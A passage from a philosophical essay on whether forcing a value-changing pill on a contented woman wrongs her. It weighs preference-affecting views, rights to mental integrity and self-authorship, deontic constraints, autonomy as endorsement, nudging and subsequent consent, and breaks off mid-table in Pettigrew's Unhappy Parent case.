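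The trouble with both forms is that they ignore the misery new desires can bring as well as the satisfaction. Imagine a man who doesn't care what happens to him in ten years. A drug will cure his cough today, but in ten years it will leave him terrified of open spaces. He has no desire now to be free of that terror, and he will have one only if he takes the drug. Presentists and necessitarians both leave that future desire out, so they must say that the drug is good for him. St. Jules rejects the corresponding restrictions in population ethics, where they would let us disregard the suffering of people our choices bring into existence.

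The necessitarian form also makes benefits depend on who is choosing. Suppose the woman's sister buys her books after she has taken the pill. The woman's new desires exist whatever her sister does, so they count, and the books benefit her. That seems right, since how she came to have these desires doesn't seem to be a reason to ignore them. But the prospect of satisfying the same desires gave the man who forced the pill on her no reason to do so. He could even buy her the books himself. A defender can accept that his gift would benefit her without agreeing that it would make up for forcing the pill on her.

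Actualists count the desires that actually come to exist, given what we do. They can condemn the drug for the cough, because if the man takes it, he will have a desire to be free of the terror. The simplest form of actualism permits an option if it is best according to the desires that exist if we choose it. If we leave the woman alone, she has only her old desires, which favour leaving her alone. If we force the pill on her, we must count her old and new desires together, and these favour the pill by 290 units to at most 240. Each option is therefore best according to the desires that exist if we choose it, so we may do either.

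This would only turn a utilitarian duty to force the pill on her into a permission. St. Jules concedes in an exchange with Chappell that not every preference-affecting view rules out replacement of this kind. To rule it out, actualists could compare complaints instead. If we force the pill on her, her old desires go unfulfilled when they could have been fulfilled, but if we don't, nobody ever has the new desires, so they aren't frustrated. This fits the judgement that the pill harms her, and it still condemns a drug that creates misery. But it gives weight to created desires when they are frustrated and not when they are satisfied, which looks lopsided to anyone who doesn't already accept the view.

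### Changing your mind by thinking

Heathwood tests our judgement about Faith by removing the pill from the case. In his version, Faith still prefers to be an astronaut, but if she thought about it for a little longer she would come to prefer being a pilot. She wouldn't learn anything new, and she can already imagine both careers fully, but being a pilot would begin to appeal to her more. On Dorsey's principle, this later preference can't be a reason to keep thinking, because she will have it only if she keeps thinking. So she ought to stop thinking and take the tests. But it hardly seems imprudent to think a bit longer about a big decision.

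Heathwood suspects that we object to Faith's pill partly because we dislike the idea of drugs making our major decisions. He thinks we are also misled because Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time and because being an astronaut seems a greater achievement than being a pilot. His second example removes all three features. Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey. The paints cost the same and last equally well, and he has never had any wishes about the colour of a future house. He now prefers white, but if he thought about it for longer, he would prefer grey and choose that. Whichever he picks, he will always be glad of his choice. Dorsey's principle implies that Riesen should choose white now and that thinking for longer would be a mistake, but Heathwood says that it doesn't matter which he does.

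He is surely right about Riesen. A defender of the preference-affecting view can partly accommodate this, because Riesen presumably already wants a house whose colour he will like, and that desire will be satisfied whichever colour he picks. The only other consideration is a mild preference for white that has lasted a few minutes, so the view implies only a tiny reason to choose white.

Heathwood's examples are relevant even though they differ from the forced pill, where someone uses a drug to remove the woman's old and deep attachments. If those features make the pill objectionable, we don't need the principle that created satisfaction counts for nothing. Perhaps old attachments count for more than new ones, in which case a large enough gain could outweigh them. Or perhaps drugs are an objectionable way to change people, which may make the act wrong without making her worse off.

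Heathwood's last case is harder for Dorsey. Steven is severely depressed, and either of two drugs would cure him permanently. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He doesn't currently care about the weather, or about whether he will later have the weather he likes. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold, so he should obviously take Drug C. But he will want cold weather only if he takes it, so on Dorsey's principle that desire can't give him a reason to take it.

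A preference-affecting view that counts created frustration does better here. Drug W would leave Steven wishing for warm weather for the rest of his life, which is bad, while Drug C wouldn't frustrate him at all. If there were also a third drug that cured him without affecting his taste in weather, Heathwood would presumably still recommend Drug C, because it would make Steven enjoy the cold. On the preference-affecting view, Drug C would be no better than the third drug. That is a little odd, but I doubt many people would give up the view because of it.

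Yu gives more ordinary examples of people who seem to have reason to change their desires. A man who badly wants to be taller can't change his height, so he would be better off wanting to be the height he is. A would-be violinist with no talent for music faces poverty and low self-esteem, and would be better off wanting to be an engineer. The preference-affecting view can support a change in both cases because the change removes frustration that the person would otherwise suffer. The same goes for the teenager with the terrible voice whose parents interest her in painting. The woman's case is different because her desires were going to be satisfied.

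### Growing up

If creating satisfied desires does nobody any good, it is hard to see why we should want children to develop new ones. An eight-year-old boy may want to drive a tram, eat pasta every night and live with his parents forever, and perhaps we could arrange all of this. If he instead travels, learns to love chemistry and falls in love, most of his childhood desires will go unfulfilled and adult ones will replace them. Few of us would think he had suffered a terrible loss, and a view that implied his parents should keep him as he was would be absurd.

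Chappell raised this kind of difficulty in his exchange with St. Jules. He gave three examples of replacement that seem clearly good: new generations replacing old ones, not blindly marrying the first person you fall in love with, and helping children develop new interests. He grants that preference-affecting views can support a new desire if it does enough to satisfy a person's other desires. For example, a boy who takes up football may make the friends he wanted. But that doesn't obviously explain everything good about his coming to love football.

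St. Jules answers that children care, or will come to care, about their own welfare, and that new interests serve it. Shared interests help them make friends, and having something to do keeps them from being bored. He treats marriage in much the same way. Someone who blindly marries her first love risks a bad marriage, which would harm her welfare and most of the other things she cares about. So she has a reason to wait, even though she might end up with desires about a different person.

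He also thinks that what looks like creating a desire is often discovering one. There may already be a fact about whether a child would enjoy an activity he has never tried. In *Some implications of radical empathy*, St. Jules (2025) gives the example of someone who is disposed to enjoy skiing. It is better for her to ski more, even if she doesn't know or expect that she would enjoy it. Yu's example of a man who has never had Burmese food but would love it fits this account well, because giving him some satisfies a taste he already has.

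This risks justifying the forced pill. The woman would enjoy reading science all day if she took it, so one might say that she is already disposed to enjoy it. A defender has to distinguish what she would enjoy as she is from what she would enjoy after an alteration. She doesn't have to become a different sort of person to like skiing, whereas the pill works by changing what she is capable of enjoying. This distinction is reasonable for a dish or a sport, but much less clear for growing up. A boy of eight isn't disposed to enjoy being married, and growing up changes what people are capable of enjoying as thoroughly as any pill.

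For that case, St. Jules can say that the boy will grow up whatever his parents do. He will acquire many of his adult desires anyway, so they count. But his upbringing also affects which desires he acquires, and two good upbringings might produce men with quite different values. On this view, his parents have no reason to choose one upbringing just because it would leave him with more satisfied desires. Their reason would have to come from his suffering, his existing dispositions, or what he will want either way.

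The view can more easily accommodate people who change their own tastes. A woman who practises the piano to increase her enjoyment of it usually wants to become someone who enjoys it. St. Jules says that such changes can be in a person's interests because they serve desires she already has. Another person's desire to change her tastes doesn't make the change good for her.

St. Jules is least willing to accept Chappell's example about generations. He is inclined to oppose replacing one generation with another unless the people replaced would on the whole prefer it, or the new people would suffer less or have fewer regrets. More generally, anyone who is neutral about creating satisfied desires will also be neutral about creating happy people, since all of a new person's desires are new. St. Jules accepts this and concludes that preventing human extinction matters less than total utilitarians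 think. Readers who think a future full of happy people would be good have a reason to doubt the preference-affecting view, however much they dislike the forced pill.

How bad the pill is for the woman may therefore depend on what she was already disposed to enjoy. Suppose that she would have loved astronomy if she had ever read about it, and that 100 of the 320 units come from reading about the stars. Those units count in favour of the pill because they satisfy a disposition she already had. They raise her score with the pill from −30 to 70, which is still below her score of 240 without it. For the pill to benefit her, more than 270 of the 320 units would have to come from things she was already disposed to enjoy.

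## The view that consent is required even for a benefit

Suppose the figures for version one are right, and the extra 50 units are a real benefit to the woman. Many people would still say that the man wronged her by forcing the pill on her. They need to explain how someone can wrong a person by making her life go better.

The simplest explanation is that the decision was hers. Competent adults may marry people their friends dislike, spend their savings on a boat, and refuse an operation that would help them, even when the surgeon is certain it would succeed. A person with authority over a matter settles it by deciding, even if she decides badly. If her refusal were only evidence about what would be good for her, someone with better evidence could set it aside.

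Michael Cholbi argues that how wrong it is to interfere with people for their own good depends on which of their rational powers the interference targets. The pill would presumably be among the worst cases, since it targets the woman's power to decide what to care about. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* objects that some of our choices harm our future selves in ways that it would be wrong to harm other people. This is a fair point about a heavy smoker, but it doesn't apply to the woman, because her refusal neglects no desire that she will have.

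### A right not to change

Authority over one's own life also covers trivial things, such as the colour of one's kitchen, but some philosophers think that changes of values need special protection. They start from L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches someone something she could learn only by having it and also changes her core values. Becoming a parent is the usual example.

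Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people have a right not to undergo experiences that would change their values, even if they would be better off for them. He grants that we often compel one another's choices for small reasons. For example, when two people meet on a footpath, one can step firmly to the right and more or less force the other to do the same, just to avoid a collision. But a reason that small doesn't justify making someone take on new values. Silver gives the example of Samuel, a strong seventeen-year-old student with enough credits to enter university a year early. His parents are entitled to make him go to school, but Silver thinks they would wrong him by making him skip his last year for university, even if he ended up happier. This would seem wrong even if he had no other plans for them to disrupt.

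Silver bases the right on self-authorship. The woman's past choices helped to make her the person she is, and by refusing the pill she affirms that person. The right protects her authorship, however good or bad the result. He adds that without some history of shaping ourselves, we would have no values of our own and would be moved only by urges.

To test what might outweigh the right, Silver imagines a man from the future demanding that Sarah Connor, from *The Terminator*, conceive the son who is needed to save humanity. Silver thinks she perhaps ought to have the child, but he is less confident that anyone may demand it of her. An extra 50 units of happiness for the woman herself is a much weaker reason than the survival of humanity. Silver also thinks that people can forfeit the right by wronging others.

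His account has an odd consequence after the pill. Silver accepts that people who have only just become autonomous lack the full protection of this right, because they haven't yet helped form their values. The woman seems to be in a similar position the morning after. If somebody then forced her to take a second pill that restored her old values, she could hardly complain that it undid values she had helped form. Ten years later she would have made many choices by her new values, and the right would presumably protect those values against the second pill.

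### The right to find out who one will become

Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when we may try to stop someone from choosing a transformative experience. For example, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent, and his brother Charlie wonders whether to talk him out of it. Akhlaghi argues that Charlie can't justify doing so by saying that parenthood would be bad for Adam, because he can't know that it would be. Even if Charlie has held his own baby, he doesn't know what it would be like for Adam to hold his. And if Charlie did know how Adam would fare, he would still have to choose between the interests Adam has now and those he would have as a father, and Akhlaghi thinks it arbitrary to favour either.

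He therefore proposes a right to revelatory autonomy, the right to decide for oneself to "discover how one's life will go and who one will become". Nobody can foresee, and so control, how a transformative experience will change them, but they can control whether to find out. Other considerations can outweigh the right, so we may stop a man who wants to know what a killing spree is like, or who wants to maim himself out of curiosity. The more likely a choice is to change someone's core values, the stronger the reason for interfering must be, so keeping someone from university needs more justification than keeping her from her first cheeseburger. Even rational argument can violate the right, for example if Charlie argues too forcefully, or as if he knew what fatherhood would be like for Adam.

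The right doesn't currently cover the forced pill, because Akhlaghi limits it to voluntary experiences. According to the University of Cambridge, he hopes to deal later with experiences people are forced into, as children might be by a divorce. The right would better protect a woman who wanted the pill and whose husband kept arguing against it. But if she has the right to find out who she would become, she should also be free to decline. That freedom is close to Silver's right, and he allows that both may be part of a more general one.

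Akhlaghi's argument also relies heavily on ignorance, but in version one we know how the woman will fare. That leaves the value of self-authorship, and he says rather little about why it should ground a right. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, object that the right can't hold for many transformative choices, and that it would hold for many choices unlikely to transform anybody. They agree with him that we interfere in such choices too readily, but think we can explain this without a new right.

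### Mental integrity

Another explanation of the wrong is based on how the pill works instead of how much it changes. The law requires doctors to get a patient's valid consent before treating her, and lawyers often explain this by her right to bodily integrity. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) discuss an analogous right to mental integrity, which protects people against certain kinds of interference with their minds without their consent. They trace the idea to a 2014 article by Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who wanted the law to recognise a right to mental self-determination, including freedom from mental manipulation and from severe interference by the state or other people. Bublitz and Merkel objected that the law protects bodies systematically but minds only in some respects, and proposed criminalising severe interventions in other people's minds.

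In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas gives two arguments for such a right. The first is that the right best explains why certain ways of influencing people seem wrong. The second is that we own ourselves, so we own our minds, and owning a thing implies a right against interference with it. On his view, the right protects us against some changes to our mental states caused by processes that do not respond to reasons for or against those changes. The clearest violations are physical interventions in the brain without consent. He thinks some psychological methods can also violate the right, such as subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which condition players with rewards.

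The forced pill is an obvious violation because it bypasses her judgement. Douglas's criterion also explains why an author doesn't need a hunter's permission to argue against hunting, since the argument changes the hunter's mind only through reasons he can assess.

The right to mental integrity and Silver's right protect people from different things. Samuel's parents don't tamper with his brain when they send him to university, and he may come to his new values by thinking about what he finds there. A loot box bypasses a player's reasoning but probably leaves his deepest commitments alone. The pill bypasses her reasoning and replaces her deepest commitments, so it violates both rights.

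Like the right to bodily integrity, a right to mental integrity would presumably have exceptions in some emergencies. A nurse may sedate a delirious man who is pulling out his drip. But unlike the woman, whose life is going well, he is in danger and isn't competent to refuse.

### How a constraint works

If she has a right against the pill, everyone else is under a constraint not to force it on her. The constraint rules out that option, and we then choose among the rest. An absolute constraint would rule it out even for a gain of 50 million units. If we instead counted the violation as a bad part of the outcome, with a value of −60 units, the total with the pill would fall from 290 to 230, which is worse than the 240 without it. But the violation would then be worth committing whenever the gain exceeded 60 units.

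Few people would go that far. If forcing the pill on her were the only way to stop an epidemic that would kill a million people, most of us would probably think it permissible. On a threshold version, the constraint applies only until enough is at stake. If the threshold is 1,000 units, a gain of 50 is far too small to justify forcing the pill on her. It doesn't even count as a weak reason that could combine with a few others to justify it, because below the threshold we don't weigh gains against the constraint at all.

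The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary. It seems strange that a man may force the pill on her for a gain of 1,001 units but not for 999. Defenders can say that the real line is vague, as many moral lines are, and that a gain of 50 is clearly below it. They also have to say how gains add up. Forcing the pill on 21 women would yield 1,050 units, but each of them would lose her values for a gain of 50. It's hard to believe that forcing the pill on one woman becomes permissible because somebody does the same to twenty others, so the threshold should apply to each violation separately.

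Her own gain may not count towards the threshold. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* (2012), a paper on manipulating people for their own good, argues that such manipulation is unlike cases of "dirty hands", in which someone breaks a general moral rule to save specific people from a terrible fate, because the manipulator wrongs the same person he wants to help. If that is right, her own gain may not count at all, and no amount of happiness could justify version one. This seems too strict for somebody who would otherwise spend years in agony, but it is plausible for a woman who is already happy and would only become happier.

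### One forced change to prevent five

Constraints lead to a well-known puzzle. Suppose a cult is about to force the pill on five people and will let them go if a doctor forces it on the woman instead. Under the constraint, the doctor must refuse, so five people lose their values instead of one. If changing people's values without consent is so bad, it seems irrational to let it happen five times to avoid doing it once.

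A total utilitarian would also tell the doctor to refuse, because if each pill adds 50 units of welfare, the cult's five victims gain 250 in total, which is more than one pill would add. Few opponents of the pill would welcome that reason. The puzzle is for people who think forced changes are bad and also accept constraints.

They can reply that a constraint doesn't require anyone to minimise violations. A man who has promised to be faithful to his wife can't excuse an affair by showing that it prevented five others. But unlike the doctor, he made a promise to a particular person.

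A better reply is that if the doctor may change the woman's values whenever this would spare a larger number of people, her claim to her own values depends on how many people changing them would spare. The same would then be true of everyone, including the five. The constraint gives each of them the status of a person whose values others may not replace to serve a further aim. The cult violates that status when it changes the values of the five, but they still have it, and they have a complaint against the cult.

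The five might answer that they would gladly give up some of that status to keep their spouses and careers. Defenders of the consent requirement must then hold that it is worse for people to have values that others may permissibly change than for a few more of them to suffer changes that nobody had a right to make. Some will find this hard to accept, particularly as the number of people affected rises. Under a threshold version of the view, the doctor could make the change without consent if the cult held fifty thousand people.

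### Why forbid a benefit?

St. Jules dislikes the pill but doubts that constraints are a good explanation of what is wrong with it. He asks what purpose a constraint would serve if the change really would be better for the woman, since it would stop people from doing her good. A constraint that only governs one's own conduct also gives a bystander no reason to stop someone else from forcing the pill on her. A bystander who believes that she will gain 50 units even has some reason to let it happen. St. Jules acknowledges that defenders could add a reason to stop others, but this wouldn't explain why anybody should prevent a benefit.

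*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* adds that, under a bare constraint, the changed person has no complaint of her own. In its example, Frank gives Jane a pair of sapphire earrings that he stole. Frank has wronged the earrings' owner, but not Jane, who likes them. If forcing a benefit on someone were wrong only because it broke a general rule, the woman would be in Jane's position, yet surely she is the one the man wronged.

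The best reply to both objections is that rights protect control as well as interests. Suppose a woman's neighbour repaints her front door while she is on holiday. He has better taste than she does, and she comes to like the colour. She still has a complaint, because it was her door and the decision was hers. Jane has no such complaint, since she was free to turn the earrings down. The woman who had to take the pill wasn't free to refuse, so her case resembles that of the repainted door.

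In English law a landowner can sue a trespasser who has done no damage, which counts against the paper's doubt that people have standing to complain when nobody has damaged their interests. Someone might also say that if the agent cares about deciding for herself, the 30 units already include her frustration at not doing so, but this treats her decision as one more desire to satisfy. Derek Parfit suggested that other people's choices are often like votes, which count fully even when the voters have no reason to vote as they do. The paper objects that the agent would be the only voter. A defender of consent can agree and reply that her vote therefore decides the matter.

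The appeal to control also explains why the rule concerns bystanders as well as the man with the pill. The right belongs to her, so a bystander has a reason to help her defend it, as he would if he saw somebody breaking into her house. The bystander can hold the man back without denying that the pill would benefit her.

But this doesn't explain every reaction. If she swallows the pill by accident and nobody could have warned her, there is no violation. Anyone who still feels sorry for her needs a different explanation, such as the preference-affecting view.

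*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* avoids the difficulty by denying that forced benefits are benefits. On its "veto power" view, goods such as love, knowledge and pleasure are good for someone only if she is willing to have them and to get them in the way she does. The man therefore can't benefit her against her will, which gives St. Jules's question a simple answer. However, the view also seems to imply that a nurse who saves a man's life by vaccinating him in his sleep, against his wishes, has done him no good. Most people would say that she did him a great deal of good and also wronged him.

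### Autonomy as endorsement

On one influential account of autonomy, it is hard to show that the pill violates the woman's autonomy, though many people would say it does. Pettigrew (2021) explains in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that Kant required an autonomous person's preferences to come only from her own will. Gerald Dworkin and other later philosophers asked for less. Her values may come from her family, her society or her genes, so long as she would endorse them on reflection. On some versions, this means that she prefers to have the preferences she has, which is called a second-order preference. A man who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not meet this condition.

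After the pill, the woman loves reading science, and when she reflects on this she is glad that she does. If autonomy consists in endorsing one's values, she is as autonomous as she was before.

Pettigrew sees a dilemma for the view that an agent should have endorsed her new values beforehand. If autonomy requires only that people endorse their preferences while they have them, an addict can count as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If it requires endorsement at some other time, many people who change through ordinary experience won't count as autonomous. For example, a man who prefers a life without children may adopt a child and come to love being a father, though he wouldn't have endorsed a father's values beforehand.

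He also asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to a series of selves within that person, each lasting until the person's values change. If it belongs to the selves, the pill replaces one autonomous self with another. If it belongs to the whole person, the pill makes a great change in the woman's life that she didn't direct, and it is easier to say what she has lost.

The choice makes a practical difference when people try to bind their future selves. In Pettigrew's example, someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media knows he will want thirty once he logs on, so he installs an app that cuts him off after five. As a whole person he is governing himself, but his earlier self has removed an option that his later self would have taken. The same problem would arise if the woman had signed a document asking her doctor to reverse any forced change to her values, and then,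 after the pill, begged him not to. The doctor may be respecting her autonomy by following the document if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but if it belongs to selves, he would be imposing her earlier self's wishes on her later one. Pettigrew offers no solution to these problems.

But the woman's defenders may not need one. The endorsement account describes the condition of a person who has certain values, whereas a violation is something one person does to another at a particular time. When the man forced the pill on her, he overrode a refusal based on values she endorsed at the time. That she was autonomous again an hour later doesn't change what he did, just as a kidnapping victim has a complaint even if she is soon freed. This argument helps less with a woman who has never thought about such pills and doesn't notice the one in her tea. Nobody overrode a choice of hers, and the endorsement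 account by itself doesn't explain why anyone should have asked her.

### Abuse of power

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) suggests that the wrong in some cases depends on who makes the change. He imagines that he has no children and prefers it that way, and that his government nudges him into adopting. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. He hasn't settled how much weight to give to the values he would have as a parent. If he had thought about it, he would have remained childless. Once he has adopted, however, he is glad to be a father. (Whether such approval makes a nudge legitimate is a further question.)

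Pettigrew concludes that the nudge doesn't trespass on his autonomy, since he endorses his new values. He still thinks it is wrong, because a government, or some other actor with great power over his life, has shaped his ends. He compares it to party political propaganda in schools. Some liberals would prohibit this on principle, and others because they expect a government with such power to use it in ways that are bad by its citizens' existing values. He doesn't object to nudging people towards ends they would have set for themselves, because that restriction limits what the government can do.

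Power does seem to make forced changes worse. A government can change millions of people, who can't easily escape it, and it can give them values that make them support it. But suppose the woman's friend slips the pill into her tea because he sincerely thinks she would be happier reading science. He holds no office and will never do it again. She seems to have much the same complaint against him as she would against a government, and perhaps another, since she trusted him.

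The friend has great power over her too, because he has the pill. But then anyone who can replace her values counts as powerful, and the appeal to power no longer explains why replacing them is wrong. We would be back to saying that nobody should do this to her without her consent.

The explanation works better for milder forms of influence, where it matters who exerts the influence. A friend who keeps inviting her to lectures, hoping she will come to love science, does nothing wrong, but a government might do wrong if it used equally gentle methods to give its citizens new ambitions. For the pill, mental integrity is a more direct explanation because it applies whether a friend or a government is responsible.

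## Whether later approval can justify the change

Once the pill has worked, the woman is glad to have taken it. Some philosophers think that this kind of later approval can substitute for consent, at least in some cases. This would be a middle position. Those who hold it agree with the defenders of consent that her own judgement matters, and with the utilitarians that her refusal beforehand needn't be decisive.

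The literature calls such approval "subsequent consent", although it comes too late to be consent in the sense used so far. The question is whether it can justify an act that lacked consent in that sense.

### Approval in place of consent

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin asked when the state may restrict people's freedom for their own good, for example by making motorcyclists wear helmets. He began with parents, who he thought were wagering that a child they restrict will later see the wisdom of the restriction. He called this "future-oriented consent" and meant it as a limit on what parents may do.

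Dworkin didn't extend the idea to adults. For them he appealed partly to agreements made in advance, as when Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. He also appealed to what fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own weaknesses, such as a compulsory waiting period before suicide. Neither argument supports the man with the pill, because the woman made no such agreement and it is hard to see why rational people would want insurance against continuing a happy life.

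Rosemary Carter, in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), did apply the idea to adults. She based her condition for justified paternalism on actual consent, and thought the condition both necessary and sufficient. As quoted in Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), it requires that the person explicitly consents beforehand, consents afterwards, or is disposed to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

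The later-approval condition fits an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him, so a stranger grabs him. The man is furious until he learns that the bridge is unsafe, and then he has no complaint. But later approval doesn't seem necessary even here. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a man who keeps condemning the interference. His reaction makes it wrong to stop him a second time, but the stranger was still right to stop him the first time, as long as the stranger didn't know how he would react.

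Whether later approval is enough to justify the change matters more for the forced pill. Van De Veer thought a person has a right until she gives it up, and he found it "surpassingly mysterious" how giving it up later could affect what somebody had already done to her.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tries to explain how someone can consent to an act after it happens. He thinks consenting to an act is essentially not minding it, which doesn't require wanting it. A man can consent to eat at his friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to eat at his own. Someone who consents gives up any right to demand compensation, and people can take that attitude after an act as easily as before it. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and asked permission only afterwards. Chwang hadn't wanted the citation, but he didn't mind it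 and told the student so.

On this account, being glad of the change afterward isn't enough to justify it. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside. The owner can be glad of how things turned out and still want the prankster to pay for the bag. Likewise, the woman could love her new life and still sue the man who forced the pill on her.

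Even if she has no wish to sue and really doesn't mind, it is doubtful that this makes his act permissible. Her attitude may settle whether he owes her damages without settling whether he should have done it. Similarly, a lender who writes off a debt gives up her claim to the money, but the borrower did owe it until then. Chwang himself wonders whether the attitude he has in mind is forgiveness. If it is, then the man did something wrong, since a wrong is what people forgive.

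Van De Veer also objected that later approval makes morality depend on luck. The man might force the pill on her, sincerely believing that she will approve, and lightning might kill her before she does. Chwang replies that ordinary consent is no different, because a surgeon might have excellent but misleading evidence that her patient agreed to an operation. Bad luck can undo either kind of consent if we judge acts by the facts, but neither kind if we judge them by what it was reasonable to expect.

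That seems a good answer, but it points to a worse problem. The man with the pill has very good reason to expect her approval, because the pill will produce it.

### Changes that produce their own approval

A self-validating change produces the approval that is offered to justify it. If later approval were enough, any such change would be justified, however bad it was. For example, a man who wanted an unpaid servant could give a woman a pill that made her long to serve him and, for the rest of her life, sincerely approve of the pill and feel grateful for it.

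Later approval is worthless as evidence if the change itself guarantees it. Normally, people's approval suggests that things went well for them, because they would probably complain if things had gone badly. Suppose half the people who undergo a forced change benefit from it. Of those who benefit, 90 per cent approve afterwards, and of those who don't, only 10 per cent do. Then 90 per cent of the people who approve have benefited. But if the change makes everybody approve, only half of those who approve have benefited, so learning that someone approves doesn't make it any more likely that they benefited.

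Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, doubts defences that treat approval as mattering in its own right, whatever it shows about benefit. Hard paternalism overrides the choices of competent, informed people for their own good. Pope argues that very few attempts to base it on consent are both coherent and morally forceful, and that even those few ultimately rely on the good the interference does. If the woman's approval matters only as a sign that she is better off, we might as well discuss directly whether she is.

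Defenders of later approval knew about this problem and added conditions to exclude such changes. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) held that consent isn't sufficient if somebody obtains it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it results from missing information or a logical error. Chwang excludes brainwashing because it bypasses the person's rational processes. He adds that what people thought before they were brainwashed surely counts for more than what they thought afterwards. Neither writer would therefore accept the woman's approval as a justification for the forced pill.

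Chwang does not say which ways of bringing about approval are acceptable, and this is hard to specify. Suppose the pill leaves the woman's reasoning intact. She thinks carefully about what happened to her, listens to every argument against it, and concludes that it was for the best. Her approval comes from reasoning, but she reasons from values the pill gave her. So the condition has to exclude approval that rests on implanted values, as well as approval that someone implants directly.

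Under that condition, later approval still counts in two kinds of case. In the first, people approve by values they had all along. The man at the bridge approves of the interference once he learns one more fact. His approval confirms that the stranger did what he would have wanted, so it doesn't show that new values can justify anything. In the second, people come to new values through an experience somebody forced on them. If Samuel, whose parents make him start university early, comes to value his new life, his approval could count under Chwang's view but not under Silver's.

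Chwang's view also has to account for a man who forces sex on unwilling women because he has good reason to believe they won't mind afterwards. This is rape, whatever they think later. Chwang suggests that sexual relations need special rules, under which a refusal often counts for more than consent given at another time. The same rules explain why a man may not proceed if a woman agreed yesterday but refuses now. Chwang doesn't say why sex needs special rules. If the reason is its intimacy, a person's deepest attachments seem intimate enough to need them too. The woman's refusal of the pill would then outweigh her later approval.

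Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, describes a real case in which approval came both before and after. On the day she was going to swing into a canyon on a rope, a woman called Jessica told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she was terrified and begged him not to, and he promised he wouldn't. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad he had.

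Sun thinks Clayton wronged Jessica, because people must always be able to withdraw consent to what others do to their bodies. She also doubts that later consent can make a nonconsensual act consensual. She admits that Clayton looks much less of a jerk once we hear Jessica's side. But that may be because Jessica had asked him to do it, whereas the woman never asked anyone for the pill.

### "As judged by themselves"

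Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, proposed a test of later approval for this much milder interference. They think a government may nudge people if doing so leaves them better off "as judged by themselves". For example, a cafeteria might list the salads first because diners tend to choose what they see first. The diners want to be healthy, so the menu helps them by their own standards.

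As Pettigrew explains the test, we imagine asking the person after the nudge whether she is glad of what she chose and whether she is glad that somebody nudged her. We ask about the nudge too because some people would rather make their own mistakes. We imagine that she answers with all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needs, and no biases or muddled thinking.

Even when nobody's values change, the weight of later approval depends heavily on what the person is judging. Pettigrew imagines someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. If his approval after retirement were enough, it would always be legitimate to nudge him into a sacrifice that made him better off, because he would later be glad of it. Pettigrew thinks this is too permissive and can't be what Thaler and Sunstein mean. The woman's later approval has a similar fault, since she now enjoys her days of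 reading and no longer misses the marriage she gave up for them.

The test is even more permissive when a nudge changes someone's values. The childless man whose government nudges him into adopting is glad of the nudge once he loves the child. More time and better evidence wouldn't change this, because his love isn't an error in reasoning. Much rougher methods might also pass the test. In a shorter piece, Pettigrew points out that a father might be grateful even for subliminal messages or emotional blackmail if they led him to have the child he loves.

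Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, now say that the test is indeterminate for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with whichever option they choose. The woman is in this position, since she will be glad afterwards whether she takes the pill or is left alone. Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfare criteria might resolve the matter, though they see serious questions about whether the two lives can be compared. In her case, that would mean comparing 290 units with 240, as the utilitarian does.

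### Harman's objection

People use much the same reasoning about their own choices. A man who doesn't feel like going for a run goes anyway because he knows he'll be glad he did. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls this "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It may be sensible for the runner, but she argued in 2009 that it isn't good reasoning in general.

Pettigrew gives his own version of one of her examples. Deborah wants a baby and has to decide whether to try to become pregnant now or in three months. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, the virus will be gone and her child won't face that risk. At the moment she much prefers to wait.

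But if she conceives now, she will most likely love the child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. A baby conceived three months later would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been a different person. She will therefore be glad that she didn't wait, but this seems a bad reason for not waiting.

Deborah's later preference needn't be a mistake. A mother who loves her son doesn't have to wish she'd had a different child, even if his prognosis is terrible. Deborah also knows all the facts, and nobody brainwashed her into loving him. The conditions that Carter and Chwang added therefore don't exclude her approval, but her approval still doesn't justify the decision.

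The mother's gladness comes from an attachment that her decision created. If she had waited, she would presumably have become just as attached to the other child and been glad she waited. The runner's case is different if he already wants to be fit, because his gladness is then evidence that running serves a desire he has whether or not he runs tonight.

A defender of later approval could reply that Deborah's decision is bad because her child will probably get cancer, and her own feelings can't make up for harm to somebody else. If the pill mostly affects the woman who takes it, her gladness may be a better guide. To answer this, we need a case in which someone's gladness is misleading about his own life.

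### Asking before and after

Pettigrew considers a simple repair to Thaler and Sunstein's test, which asks for people's approval only after a nudge. The repaired test would allow a nudge only if people would approve of it both before and after. This would rule out nudging the contentedly childless man into adopting. It would also rule out the forced pill, because the woman refuses it beforehand.

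But the repaired test allows some changes that it should forbid. In a case Pettigrew calls Unhappy Parent, a man is deciding whether to adopt. He greatly values the idea of being a parent, and values the childless life only slightly less. If he adopts, he will come to think poorly of life as a parent, and even more poorly of life without the child. These are the values he places on the two lives:

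| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |
| Later, if he doesn't adopt | 120 | 128 |

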